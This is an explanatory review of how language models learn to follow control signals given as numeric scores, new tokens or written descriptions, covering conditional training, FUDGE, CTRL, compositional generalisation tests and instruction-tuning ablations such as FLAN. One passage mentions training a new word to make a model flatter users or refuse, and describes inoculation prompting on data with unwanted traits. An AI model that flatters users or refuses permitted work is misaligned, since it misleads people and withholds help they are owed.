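# Numeric Tags and Verbal Descriptions as Control Signals for Language Models

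## What a control signal is and how a model learns to obey one

A control signal is a piece of text, a token or a number that a person gives a language model to select how it should carry out a task. If the task is to write a review of a coffee grinder, the control signal determines whether the review praises the grinder or complains about it. Developers use such signals to set the topic, length, politeness or quality of an output and, in recent models, the amount of reasoning before an answer. The property being controlled is called the attribute, and each of its settings is called a value.

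Suppose a developer wants a model to write a review at the fourth step of a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The developer can write the number 4, which is a scalar score. The developer can also use a control token, a vocabulary item that stands for the fourth step. This can be a new item that occurs in no earlier text or an existing one. Or the developer can write "mildly positive", a verbal description. All three specify the same kind of review, but a model that has learned to follow the number may behave differently from one that has learned to follow the phrase when the product, sentiment or phrasing differs from the training examples.

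### Conditional training

A language model works on tokens, the words and word fragments of a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network takes as input, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. Training adjusts the model's parameters, including the embeddings, to make the training texts more probable. Pretraining does this on a very large general corpus, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

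Conditional training is the same procedure with a label in front. The developer collects examples that each hold a task x, an output y and a control signal c that describes y, and then adjusts the parameters to maximise

log p(y | x, c)

summed over the examples. Here x is the request for a review, y is a review that some customer wrote, and c is the sentiment on record for it. Nothing in the data has to spell out what the signal means. Lukewarm praise follows a 4 and complaints follow a 1, and a network that makes use of this predicts better than one that ignores it. Afterwards the user supplies whichever c they want.

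Bayes' rule shows what such a model should end up doing:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(y | x) · p(c | x, y)

The probability of producing a given review under the signal is proportional to the probability of producing it without the signal, times the probability that a review like it would carry that signal. Suppose that without any signal the model writes a lukewarm review with probability 0.01 and a glowing one with probability 0.02, and that labellers would give a 4 to the lukewarm review 60% of the time and to the glowing one 10% of the time. The products are 0.006 and 0.002, so under the signal 4 the lukewarm review is three times as likely as the glowing one, whereas without the signal it was half as likely.

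Conditional training puts both factors into one network, but some methods compute them separately. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a second, smaller model to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute. It then multiplies the two models' probabilities at every token. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) starts from the same product for whole texts.

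The signal enters the formula only through p(c | x, y), which describes which outputs carry which label. Renaming every 4 as a new token, or as "mildly positive", therefore doesn't change the result. With unlimited data and perfect training, the formats would be interchangeable for every signal and every kind of request in the training set. Any difference between them must come from limited data, imperfect training, or requests outside the training set, where the examples don't determine what the network will do.

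The formula also doesn't explain why a network learns to use the signal. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source from the text so far, and a few Reddit-like sentences can make it write like Reddit. A model that receives the source as an input doesn't have to infer it. The lowest loss it can reach drops by exactly the amount of information the signal adds to the context about the coming text. A signal that only repeats the context doesn't lower the loss, so training doesn't push the network to depend on it. For example, if every request for a one-star review already mentions that the grinder broke in two days, the model can do well without using the score. Partly to avoid this problem, Castillo and colleagues splice documents together during pretraining, which makes the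 preceding text a poorer guide to what follows.

Large-scale use of the method goes back to *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019). The team, at Salesforce Research, trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text, starting every sequence with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. Further codes could follow, such as a rating. The model generated praise for a hair product after "Reviews Rating: 5.0", and a complaint about a flimsy case and a screen protector that did not fit after "Reviews Rating: 1.0". Web addresses also worked as codes. An invented news link about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced text about Bush, Obama or Trump, depending on the year in the link. The politics code also worked with an opening in French, a pairing absent from the training data. The paper presents these results as sample outputs,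 without success rates. They show that conditional training can work with numbers, words and whole addresses, but the paper does not compare these kinds of signal.

### Where a signal gets its meaning

A new token starts with no meaning. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard practice is to start every new token at the average of all existing embeddings. Five new tokens for five levels of sentiment would therefore start out identical, including "very negative" and "very positive", and the model could learn to distinguish them only from the training examples. Chen and colleagues found that in recommendation systems, which add thousands of tokens at once, fine-tuning did not fully restore the missing distinctions. A preliminary stage that paired each item's tokens with a description in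 words did better. The problem may be smaller with only five sentiment tokens.

Examples can be enough to teach a model a new control signal. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) froze a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and trained only the embedding of one added word. They initialised it from an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single", and used 2,100 examples per concept. Over seven concepts, including flattery, refusal and short answers, the new words closed on average 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The result was weakest for long answers, at 36%. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) likewise initialised their new token as a copy of "thing". They studied inoculation prompting, which means fine-tuning a model on data with an unwanted trait under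 a prompt that asks for the trait, then deploying the model without that prompt.

Pretraining has already linked a phrase like "mildly positive" to many opinions, comparisons and near-synonyms, so fine-tuning only has to connect those associations to the task. A signal's prior meaning is what it evokes in a model before any training on that signal. This meaning is a property of the model and may differ from what a human reader would take from the words. For example, Hewitt and colleagues trained an added word to make Gemma give one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of that word, one suggestion was "lack". Asking the unmodified model for "a lack answer" then cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

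A word's prior meaning also comes from training data, and *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the data can make an unrelated word work as a cue for reasoning. The team worked mainly with Olmo-3-7B, a model with public training data, in its base form, before any training to follow instructions. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the data for a late stage of its pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data and ran the stage again. They then supplied the first tokens of each answer and let the model continue. When answers opened with "Chicken", accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics problems was 2.4% for the model trained on unedited data and 37.2% for the model trained on the edited data. The latter model scored 38.3% with "Okay".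 In other settings, "chicken" still meant a bird or food.

The same thing happened with an instruction in the prompt. After Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, level with "Think step by step" at 15%. So an arbitrary string can have the same effect as a meaningful one if it appears in the same contexts in the training data. In these experiments, though, the substitute replaced the original phrase throughout billions of tokens, and a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples gives a new token far less exposure. Old associations also persisted when the new data did nothing to change them. "Okay" kept its effect after it disappeared from this stage of training, and lost it, falling to 0.2%, only when the researchers used it to introduce questions. The effect also depends on the model, since none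 of the openings they tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Symbol, prior meaning and information

A score and a description can differ at once in the kind of symbol they use, the prior meaning of that symbol, and how much information it carries about the output.

Numbers already have meaning for a pretrained language model before it learns to treat them as control signals. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) recovered the values of integers from 0 to 999 from their embeddings with near-perfect accuracy in every model they examined except OLMo 2 32B. A model therefore already represents a 4 written as text as falling between 3 and 5, and very likely associates it with the four-star reviews in its pretraining data. Training or an explanation still has to supply the direction of the developer's scale. A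 new token created for the fourth step initially carries no information about its position or the scale's direction.

Degree words are in the same position. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training two models to follow keywords such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions ahead of the user's request. Higher levels lengthen the reasoning on average. Here "low" and "high" are both trained control signals and ordinary English words, so good behaviour under them cannot be credited to the training alone. Named levels are now common. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on company data, ran GPT-6 Astra at four levels, and its mean score rose from 33.3 at low effort to 51.8 at extra-high. A higher level does not always produce a higher score, however, as Qwen 3.8 Max scored 21.1 at low, 26.3 at medium and 24.4 at high.

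A five-level score can carry at most log₂ 5 bits of information, about 2.3, and only if all five levels are equally common. If 60% of the reviews are fives, 20% fours, 10% threes, 5% twos and 5% ones, the score carries about 1.7 bits. Replacing the numerals with five new tokens or five fixed phrases doesn't change this amount. A free sentence such as "likes the motor, hates the noise, would buy it again" can carry much more. If free sentences beat scores in an experiment, the extra information may fully explain the difference.

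Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) come close to separating these factors in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They pretrained 1.6-billion-parameter models with a label in front of each document for the first 90% of training and no labels for the rest, then measured average performance on ten ordinary tasks without labels.

| Label before each document | Readable words? | What it tells apart | Average score |
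|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.7 |
| Domain name of the website | Yes | Individual sites | 56.7 |
| The same name, replaced by a random string | No | Individual sites | 56.7 |
| Ending of the domain name only, such as "org" | Yes | Broad classes of site | 56.2 |
| Topic in two or three words | Yes | Subjects | 56.6 |

Random strings did as well as readable names, but the cruder label, though still readable, lost half the gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) similarly reports that fine-grained labels let a model match in 60 billion tokens the performance that standard pretraining reached in 100 billion, while coarse labels brought no noticeable speed-up. The general benefit to pretraining depended on how much information the labels carried rather than on their readability. Each score in the table comes from a single run, though Gao and colleagues estimate that the variation between runs is low.

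A user steering the finished model may want a label that was never in the training data. Gao and colleagues made up a website address to suit each task and put it before the questions. The average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2 for the model trained with readable domain names, and from 55.7 to 55.8 for the model trained without labels. Training with readable labels let the model respond to addresses it had not been taught. Random strings would be unlikely to allow this, because a new string would have nothing in common with those used in training.

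### Four tests of generalisation

Models follow a signal more easily on examples like those in training than on unfamiliar ones. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (Zhang, Glass and He, 2022) tests models on unseen attribute values, unseen combinations of values and unseen commands. A fourth test could use unseen contexts.

Testing a model in a new context means giving it a familiar signal in an unfamiliar task. For example, a model that learned a sentiment signal from reviews of kitchen appliances might have to write a mildly positive hotel review or letter of reference. Signals in any format can be tested this way.

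A user may want an attribute value that was missing from the training data. Suppose the training reviews cover every step except the middle one. The model can draw on the prior meaning of the word "neutral", or on the position of 3 between 2 and 4. But a new token for the middle step has had no examples, so its embedding is still at its initial value. Zhang and colleagues point out that any system that picks its attributes from a fixed set of codes cannot, as it stands, accept a value from outside that set.

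A new combination pairs values that each appeared in training but never together. For example, the training set might contain long, mildly positive reviews and short, very negative ones, and the user asks for a short, mildly positive one. Handling such a request correctly is called compositional generalisation. New tokens are at no disadvantage here, because each has had its own training examples. The difficulty is whether the model learned sentiment and length as separate attributes.

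A model should respond the same way when a signal is reworded without changing its meaning, for example from "mildly positive" to "fairly favourable" or from 4 to "four out of five". This is called paraphrase generalisation. A new control token has no paraphrases, so the test doesn't apply to it. For phrases, generalisation depends heavily on how varied the training commands were, so Zhang and colleagues generated theirs from a grammar, a set of rewriting rules that turns one combination of values into many different sentences.

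## Topic, sentiment and length given as codes or as sentences

Zhang and colleagues trained the same language model to control the same attributes in two formats, learned codes and English commands. They used AG News, which consists of short news items on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology), and Yelp Review, which consists of customer reviews with one to five stars. The attributes were topic and length for the news, and sentiment and length for the reviews. Length was divided into three bands for the news and five for the reviews. A separate classifier judged whether each output had the right topic or sentiment.

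The model, GPT-2 small, dates from 2019 and has about 120 million parameters. Models like it don't follow written instructions without extra training, so it had to learn to use the commands from the fine-tuning examples. A current model would follow a request for a short, negative restaurant review in nearly any wording without fine-tuning. The scores for sentences are therefore a poor guide to how well current models follow them, and the experiment is more useful for comparing how a model learns each format.

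### The prefix model, the grammar and FUDGE

The simpler of the two methods in the experiment is the prefix model, which puts the control signal before the text and uses ordinary conditional training. With codes, each value gets a new, randomly initialized embedding, so a short sports item begins with the embedding for "sports" followed by the one for "short". With sentences, the text instead follows a command such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic". In either format, the model has to learn some of the signal's meaning from the examples. For instance, a "medium-length" news item has 44 to 56 tokens, a range the English phrase doesn't specify.

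The commands come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, whose rules each replace a placeholder with one of several alternatives, picked at random. The grammar first picks a sentence pattern with slots for a verb, a kind of text and the attributes. It then fills the slots. The verb may be "generate", "show me" or "I need", and attribute values can also be reworded, with business becoming "commerce" or very negative becoming "terrible". A last step corrects small errors such as "a AG news report". The team first tried a neural network, which produced more varied commands but didn't always state the right attributes.

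The other method is Yang and Klein's FUDGE, whose second model, the discriminator, reweights the language model's choices at every token:

p(next token | text so far, a) ∝ p(next token | text so far) · p(a | text so far, next token)

where a is the attribute value the user wants. Suppose a review begins "The waiter was", and the language model gives "friendly" a probability of 5% and "rude" 2%. If the discriminator puts the chance of a very negative review at 1% after "friendly" and 60% after "rude", the products are 0.0005 and 0.012, and "rude" becomes 24 times as likely as "friendly". To control two attributes, FUDGE trains a discriminator for each and multiplies their probabilities.

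Zhang and colleagues adapted FUDGE to commands written as sentences by training a single discriminator to predict whether an unfinished text matches the whole command. For each training text, they generated one true command and one false command, which had the wrong topic or sentiment, the wrong length, or both. The sentence version makes a yes-or-no prediction, whereas the original picks one of four or five values. To separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the command format, they also built a version of FUDGE that uses codes but makes a yes-or-no prediction for each value.

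### When the training data cover everything

The table gives the share of outputs with both attributes correct when every topic, sentiment and length was in the training data.

| Method | Signal | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix model | Codes | 0.574 | 0.590 |
| Prefix model | Sentences | 0.612 | 0.547 |
| FUDGE, original | Codes | 0.880 | 0.564 |
| FUDGE, yes-or-no prediction | Codes | 0.918 | 0.805 |
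| FUDGE, yes-or-no prediction | Sentences | 0.914 | 0.640 |

In the prefix model, sentences do slightly better on news and codes do slightly better on reviews. Bayes' rule predicts this near parity for signals that all occur in training. The small differences don't deserve much weight, and two of the figures seem inconsistent. With codes, the prefix model got both attributes right in 57.4% of news items but the length right in only 55.9%. Since length is one of the two attributes, these figures must come from different sets of outputs or contain an error.

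With FUDGE, sentences beat the original version on both datasets, but the sentence version also uses yes-or-no predictions. Codes that use the same kind of prediction do at least as well as sentences, and much better on Yelp, so the advantage over the original doesn't show that English helps.

### Commands in new words

Zhang and colleagues used 20 new handwritten templates to test how well models generalise to paraphrased commands. They compared models trained on commands from the grammar with models trained on 20 or 40 fixed templates. Earlier work on instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks described in words, had used only about ten templates per task. The last row of the table repeats the scores on commands from the grammar.

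| Training commands | Test commands | Prefix model, AG News | Prefix model, Yelp | FUDGE, AG News | FUDGE, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 templates | New | 0.458 | 0.177 | 0.603 | 0.148 |
| 40 templates | New | 0.424 | 0.216 | 0.664 | 0.249 |
| Grammar | New | 0.505 | 0.250 | 0.826 | 0.462 |
| Grammar | Grammar | 0.612 | 0.547 | 0.914 | 0.640 |

The grammar gave the best result in all four columns. Since only the training commands differed, this is good evidence that varied wording causes better generalisation to paraphrases. The grammar's advantage was that it could fill each sentence pattern in many ways. The number of patterns was probably not the reason, because the grammar had only about as many as the smaller template set. A model trained on a few fixed sentences can rely on any detail that always accompanies a given request, but when those details keep changing, only the words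 that name the attributes are a dependable clue. Doubling the number of fixed templates helped less consistently, and the prefix model's score on news fell.

Even with the grammar, the prefix model's score on Yelp fell by more than half, from 0.547 to 0.250, when commands were worded in new ways. Sentiment accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.443 and length accuracy from 0.919 to 0.721. Codes have no paraphrases, so for someone who would otherwise type commands freely, it is fairer to compare the codes' Yelp score of 0.590 with the 0.250. For a model as weak as GPT-2 small, sentences made the system easier to instruct but much less reliable.

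### A topic missing from training

Zhang and colleagues next removed one news topic from the fine-tuning data and then asked for it by name. They repeated this for each of the four topics and averaged the results. The prefix model produced the missing topic 22.2% of the time, compared with 96.7% for topics it had seen. Naming the topic still had a real effect, because a model fine-tuned on the same three topics and given no command produced the fourth only 0.9% of the time. That model is the right baseline here, rather than the 25% expected from guessing among four topics.

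The errors also show partial understanding. When asked for business news, the model wrote about China's stock market, which fits the request but probably draws on the world news it had seen. When asked for a world topic in another test, it wrote about India launching a space station.

Adding three other news datasets, with no topics that overlapped with the originals, raised the score for the missing topic to 44.8%. The extra topics gave the model more practice connecting a topic's name with an article's content. The test couldn't include codes, because they have no way to name a new topic. The result is evidence that sentences let a model handle a new topic, which codes don't, although the model did so unreliably.

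FUDGE did far worse with sentences, at 3.8%. Its discriminator can only reweight the language model's 200 most likely tokens at each step, and a language model fine-tuned without sports news seldom generates a sports story. When the team put the missing topic back into the language model's training text but not the discriminator's, the score rose to 20.3%. The same change made almost no difference to the prefix model.

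Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested sentences more directly in *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*. They fine-tuned T0-11B to obey constraints on keywords, grammar, content, style and length. They left political slant, humour and politeness out of the training, then tested the model on these with five examples in the prompt. One version received every constraint as an instruction in English. Another received them in raw form, both in training and in the test.

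With instructions, the model satisfied 83.4% of requests for political slant and 87.3% of requests for the two missing styles, compared with 67.7% and 65.1% without them. On constraints that were in the training data, leaving out the instructions lowered the rate by only about two to five points. Instructions therefore helped most on constraints that the training data did not cover. They also helped more than the examples did, since the model still reached 79.8% and 83.1% with instructions alone.

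This experiment favours sentences because T0 had already learned to follow written instructions on many tasks. The raw constraints can also contain English, such as "the sentiment is positive", so the experiment compares full instructions with terse labels. New tokens would probably have done worse than those labels. Zhou and colleagues also found that using several templates for each constraint added less than one point. This is consistent with the benefit of varied commands for GPT-2, because the experiment tested new constraints, not new wordings.

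### New combinations of familiar values

Zhang and colleagues tested compositional generalisation by leaving length out of the training commands for one topic, such as sports, while still combining it with the other topics. The model then had to write about the chosen topic at a given length. The prefix model did almost as well as when it was trained on all combinations, getting both attributes right in 59.3% of news items (compared with 61.2%) and 53.7% of reviews (compared with 54.7%).

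The researchers did not run the prefix model with codes on this test, so the small loss does not show that sentences compose better than codes. Codes might have lost just as little. The test was also fairly mild, because the training data still contained sports items of every length, and only the mention of length was missing from their commands.

FUDGE with sentences fell from 91.4% to 54.8% on news and from 64.0% to 4.6% on reviews, so using sentences doesn't guarantee good composition. Its outputs also became repetitive and less fluent. Part of the fall may be because the researchers gave the discriminator less weight in this test to limit repetition. They didn't test the original FUDGE with codes either, which might have done better because it has separate discriminators for topic and length and never has to interpret the combination as a whole.

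### Harder combinations for codes

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) built a stricter test, CompMCTG, in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*. It removes all texts with the tested combinations from the training data, so a model asked for a positive review of a Mexican restaurant in the past tense may have seen none in training. It covers four sets of reviews, each with 8 to 40 combinations of values such as sentiment, tense and type of cuisine. The easiest split leaves out one combination at a time. A harder split leaves out half of them, chosen so that the pairs of values in the test differ as much as possible from those in training. The hardest keeps only enough combinations for every value to appear at least once.

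The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium with control codes in the manner of CTRL. Average accuracy per attribute fell from 78.9% on familiar combinations to 75.1% on new ones in the easiest split, from 77.8% to 70.0% in the middle one, and from 77.9% to 65.9% in the hardest. Codes can therefore compose fairly well, but they do worse when training covers fewer combinations. The drop also depends heavily on the choice of split, and it almost disappeared on the dataset with 40 combinations when the team left out a random half. Zhong and colleagues also changed the training method to rehearse recombinations of the training values, which improved accuracy on new combinations in 94.4% of cases, by up to 3.64 points.

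FUDGE fell from 59.4% to 42.1% even in the easiest split. Random guessing would average about 41% over the four datasets, so FUDGE had lost nearly all control. Its discriminator had a separate output for each complete combination and no training examples for the missing combinations, which helps explain the drop.

Zhong and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT by giving them five examples in the prompt. The prompts called the values "cuisine-0" or "gender-1", so the models couldn't use what they knew about Asian food or women's reviews. In the easiest split, LLaMA-2's score fell from 62.6% on familiar combinations to 40.8% on new ones, which is no better than guessing, and ChatGPT's fell from 56.6% to 49.2%. However, all five examples had exactly the requested values for familiar combinations, while those for new combinations were chosen at random. The drops therefore reflect less helpful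 examples as well as any difficulty with composition.

### Words as a starting point for codes

Another approach is to build codes out of words. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, trained a dialogue model to control a reply's emotion and its act, such as asking a question or giving information. The training data had 18 combinations of emotion and act, and the test data had 6 others. With ordinary control codes, accuracy was lower on the new combinations than on the familiar ones, by 3.9 points for emotion and 9.7 points for act.

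Their own method starts from the existing embeddings of the words for each value, such as "happiness", and passes them all through the same small network. It lost only 0.4 and 0.1 points, but it had an extra training objective, which rewarded the model for making the correct reply more likely under the right combination than under wrong ones. Accuracy on new combinations was 70.7% for emotion and 39.0% for act with this objective, and 60.4% and 38.1% without it. A method that learned a separate prompt for each value, without using the words, scored 60.9% and 36.8%. That method differs from the word-based one in other ways too, but its scores are similar to those of the word-based method without the extra objective, so they are no evidence that the words themselves helped.

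Results can also depend on how the system constructs a code. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) studied models in which a code is a list of numbers that an encoder computes from an existing review, with a separate part for each attribute. A user who wants a new review has no text to encode, so the system must derive a code from the requested values. One way is to adjust the numbers until the model's own classifiers predict those values. This produced codes three to seven times further from the training codes than codes that worked, and the generated text was often repetitive or off-topic. Accuracy stayed within five percentage points of the 42.5% expected by chance, even for combinations of values seen in training.

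Bing and Shao then trained a small network to predict the average code for a set of values. With the same language models, accuracy on an unseen combination rose, ranging from 55% for a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to 76% for a LLaMA model with a billion. A system may therefore fail to combine codes because of how it produces them, even when its language model can handle the combination.

### A direct comparison in image generation

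None of these language experiments trains the same model separately on codes and on sentences, then tests both versions on the same new combinations. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with image generators in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The models were trained on four of the eight combinations and tested on generating the other four. One version received the attributes as codes, and the other received a description converted into numbers by CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

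A diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise, got 98.4% of the new combinations right with codes and 65.6% with text. Text also reduced accuracy on familiar combinations, from 97.3% to 74.2%, so composition explains only part of the gap. Accuracy with text fell a further 8.6 points on new combinations, but accuracy with codes did not fall. On the combination furthest from the training data, the model scored 96.9% with codes and 48.4% with text. For MaskGIT, which builds images from a fixed set of visual tokens, the format made almost no difference, at 39.5% and 39.4%.

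Farid and colleagues attribute the diffusion model's lower accuracy with descriptions to the information that words leave out. The word "large" covers many sizes, and a description often omits an attribute altogether. When they trained the model on descriptions that sometimes left one out, its accuracy on the furthest combination fell to 1.6%. CLIP may also have contributed, since the diffusion model received the words only through it. A language model processes words directly, so this finding may not apply to text generation. The result does show that descriptions are not automatically better than codes for combining familiar values, and can be worse when they specify the output less completely.

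## Dataset names or written instructions in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model on a mix of many tasks, for example news articles with the request "Summarise this article" and film reviews with the question "Is this review positive or negative?" The aim is a model that can do a task it was not trained on when a user describes it. The text accompanying the input selects the whole task, whereas the commands in the GPT-2 experiments selected only a topic, a sentiment or a length. The developer still has to choose whether to mark each task with a short tag or a sentence.

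Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) compared dataset names with written instructions in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contains no worked examples of the task.

### Three ways to train FLAN

The Google Research team instruction-tuned LaMDA-PT, a language model with 137 billion parameters, and named the result FLAN. They sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve clusters of similar tasks, such as translation or sentiment analysis. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates, each an instruction with a gap for the input. Up to three of these reversed the task, for example by making it writing a film review instead of judging whether one is positive. To test FLAN on an unfamiliar kind of task, they left that task's whole cluster out of fine-tuning. The version they tested on translation was therefore not fine-tuned on any translation datasets, although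 about 10% of its pretraining data was not in English.

Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the model in two other ways to find out what the instructions contributed. In one, a tag with the name of the task and dataset came before each input, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs." In the other, the input was only "The dog runs." and the target output was "Le chien court." They tested every version with written instructions, because an input with no label does not specify the task. They also tested the tag-trained version with tags.

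| Fine-tuning | Test prompt | Inference | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prompts written for GPT-3 | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.4 |
| Inputs and outputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Tags | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Tags | Tags | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
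| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |

Inference here means judging whether one text follows from another, and closed-book question answering means answering factual questions from memory. Most scores are percentages of correct answers, but the translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The first row averages the paper's separate results for LaMDA-PT on the same datasets. Those results used different prompts from the other rows, so they are only a rough baseline.

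Training on many tasks did not help by itself, since the model trained with neither dataset names nor instructions did no better on average than LaMDA-PT. Dataset names gave about half the improvement that instructions did. They beat instructions only on the inference cluster, and that lead depends on CB, a dataset with only 56 test examples. Without CB, both versions average about 54 on the cluster.

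The tags consist of English words, which limits what the experiment can show about format. "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]" names both the operation and the target language, and a pretrained model has already learned something about each. A dataset's name is less helpful. "BoolQ" doesn't indicate to a model that the answer should be yes or no, unless its pretraining data included a description of BoolQ. An arbitrary code for an unseen task would give the model no information about the task, and the researchers did not test one. They compared terse English with full English, and the full version also contained more information.

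On translation and closed-book questions, the model trained on tags scored four points higher when tested with instructions than with tags, even though it had never trained on instructions. So some of the benefit comes from the information in an instruction at test time, which the model can use because of knowledge from pretraining. Training on instructions added almost nine more points on average.

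The variety of wordings is probably not the reason, since Wei and colleagues found little difference in a separate test when they trained with one, four or ten templates per dataset. The templates that reversed tasks may have helped, since they are effectively extra tasks. The results also come from a model that was very large for its time. At 8 billion parameters and below, instruction tuning made FLAN worse at unseen tasks.

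### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

If models improve because they understand their instructions, wrong instructions should make them perform worse. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on natural language inference, where a model judges whether one text follows from another. Some of their templates described the task properly, for example by putting "Are we justified in saying" before the second text. Others asked about something else, such as whether the sentiment was positive, or inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes. The rest joined the two texts with nothing added. The models included GPT-3 and T0, an instruction-tuned model whose training had left out inference. Most were fine-tuned on 4 to 256 examples, while GPT-3 received its examples in the prompt.

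Models learned just as fast with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. Misleading questions gave mixed results, but every model did worse with at least one kind than with proper instructions. Most models did far worse with no added text. The words that stood for the answers mattered much more than the template. After 32 examples, ALBERT, a small model, scored 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant the second text followed from the first than when "no" did. T0 learned faster from an irrelevant question with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a proper instruction with the answers "cat" and "dog".

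Much of this result follows from using the same task and template for every example in a run, since the model then had little need to depend on the template. The experiment shows that a model can learn a single task without using its description, but not what happens when only the description identifies the task.

The results without examples are more troubling. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with the prompt "Is that grammatically correct?" All the texts were grammatical, so a model that answered that question correctly would have scored 52.7%. With a complaint about Middle English inflections in the prompt, T0++ still scored 72%. It may treat a pair of texts followed by a yes-or-no choice as an inference task, or something close to it, regardless of the words between the texts. Even so, T0++ did significantly better on average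 with proper instructions than with any other group of templates, and it was the only model to do so.

### How much of the gain is format

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, altered the instructions used for instruction tuning. Their dataset had 756 training tasks and 119 different test tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples. They reduced the definitions of classification tasks to a list of permitted answers, such as "Label: 1. Label: 2.", and deleted the definitions of most other tasks. They trained and tested a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the altered dataset.

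The model did almost as well as one with full definitions. The larger LLaMA-7B also lost little performance. Its classification accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.6%, and its overlap with the reference answers on the other tasks fell from 48.8 to 45.8.

However, the worked examples stayed in the prompt during both training and testing. A person who sees "soda : can" and must complete "water : ?" can work out the task without a definition, and a model may do the same. FLAN had no examples in its ablation and had to infer the task from the tag or instruction. This difference may explain much of the apparent conflict between the two papers.

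Kung and Peng also trained models on worked examples that had the right format but wrong answers. With up to 50 training items per task, this made almost no difference. But scores fell for every model when the test prompts contained wrong examples, so even the models trained on wrong examples used the examples at test time.

Their most useful result concerns what the models had learned instead. Before instruction tuning, T5 gave a permitted answer to only 27% of classification questions, and 12.8% of its answers were correct. Training on a single item from each task raised these figures to 97% and 43%. Dividing one by the other shows where the improvement came from:

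- before training, 12.8 / 27 ≈ 47% of permitted answers were correct
- after training, 43 / 97 ≈ 44% of permitted answers were correct

The model had learned to give answers in the right form, but it had not become better at choosing among the permitted answers. Randomly guessing among them scores 42.6%. With 200 items per task, the model reached 52%, only about nine points above random guessing.

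A model's score can also understate its ability if it doesn't answer in the required format. T0 scored 34.0% on the same classification tasks, below random guessing, because only 65% of its answers were permitted ones. When the researchers restricted it to permitted answers, it scored 51.3%.

Some of FLAN's gain on inference and reading comprehension could be of this kind, since many of those questions have a short list of possible answers. Translation has no such list, but part of the gain there also comes from learning what sort of response to give. When asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, LaMDA-PT continued the story with "The dog runs after the cat". But a model that has learned to translate still needs the prompt to specify whether to use French or German.

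### Rewording the instructions

To test paraphrase generalisation, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students to write instructions for tasks in two large benchmarks, then compared these with instructions from the models' training data. Flan-T5-11B, an open model trained on a later FLAN collection, scored 61.4% with the training instructions and 59.2% with the new ones. Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model trained on machine-written instructions, fell from 44.1% to 38.5%. The largest drop was Alpaca-7B's on tasks with several classes, where accuracy fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. The paper's summary gives an average drop of over five points, though its detailed results for five models average 3.8. The drop did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

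Sun and colleagues also gave Flan-T5-11B instructions that it had seen in training but that belonged to a different task. On average, these worked better than correct instructions with unfamiliar wording. The researchers chose wrong instructions that called for the same form of answer as the right task, so the model still received a familiar cue to the correct format. This weakens the evidence that familiarity matters more than meaning.

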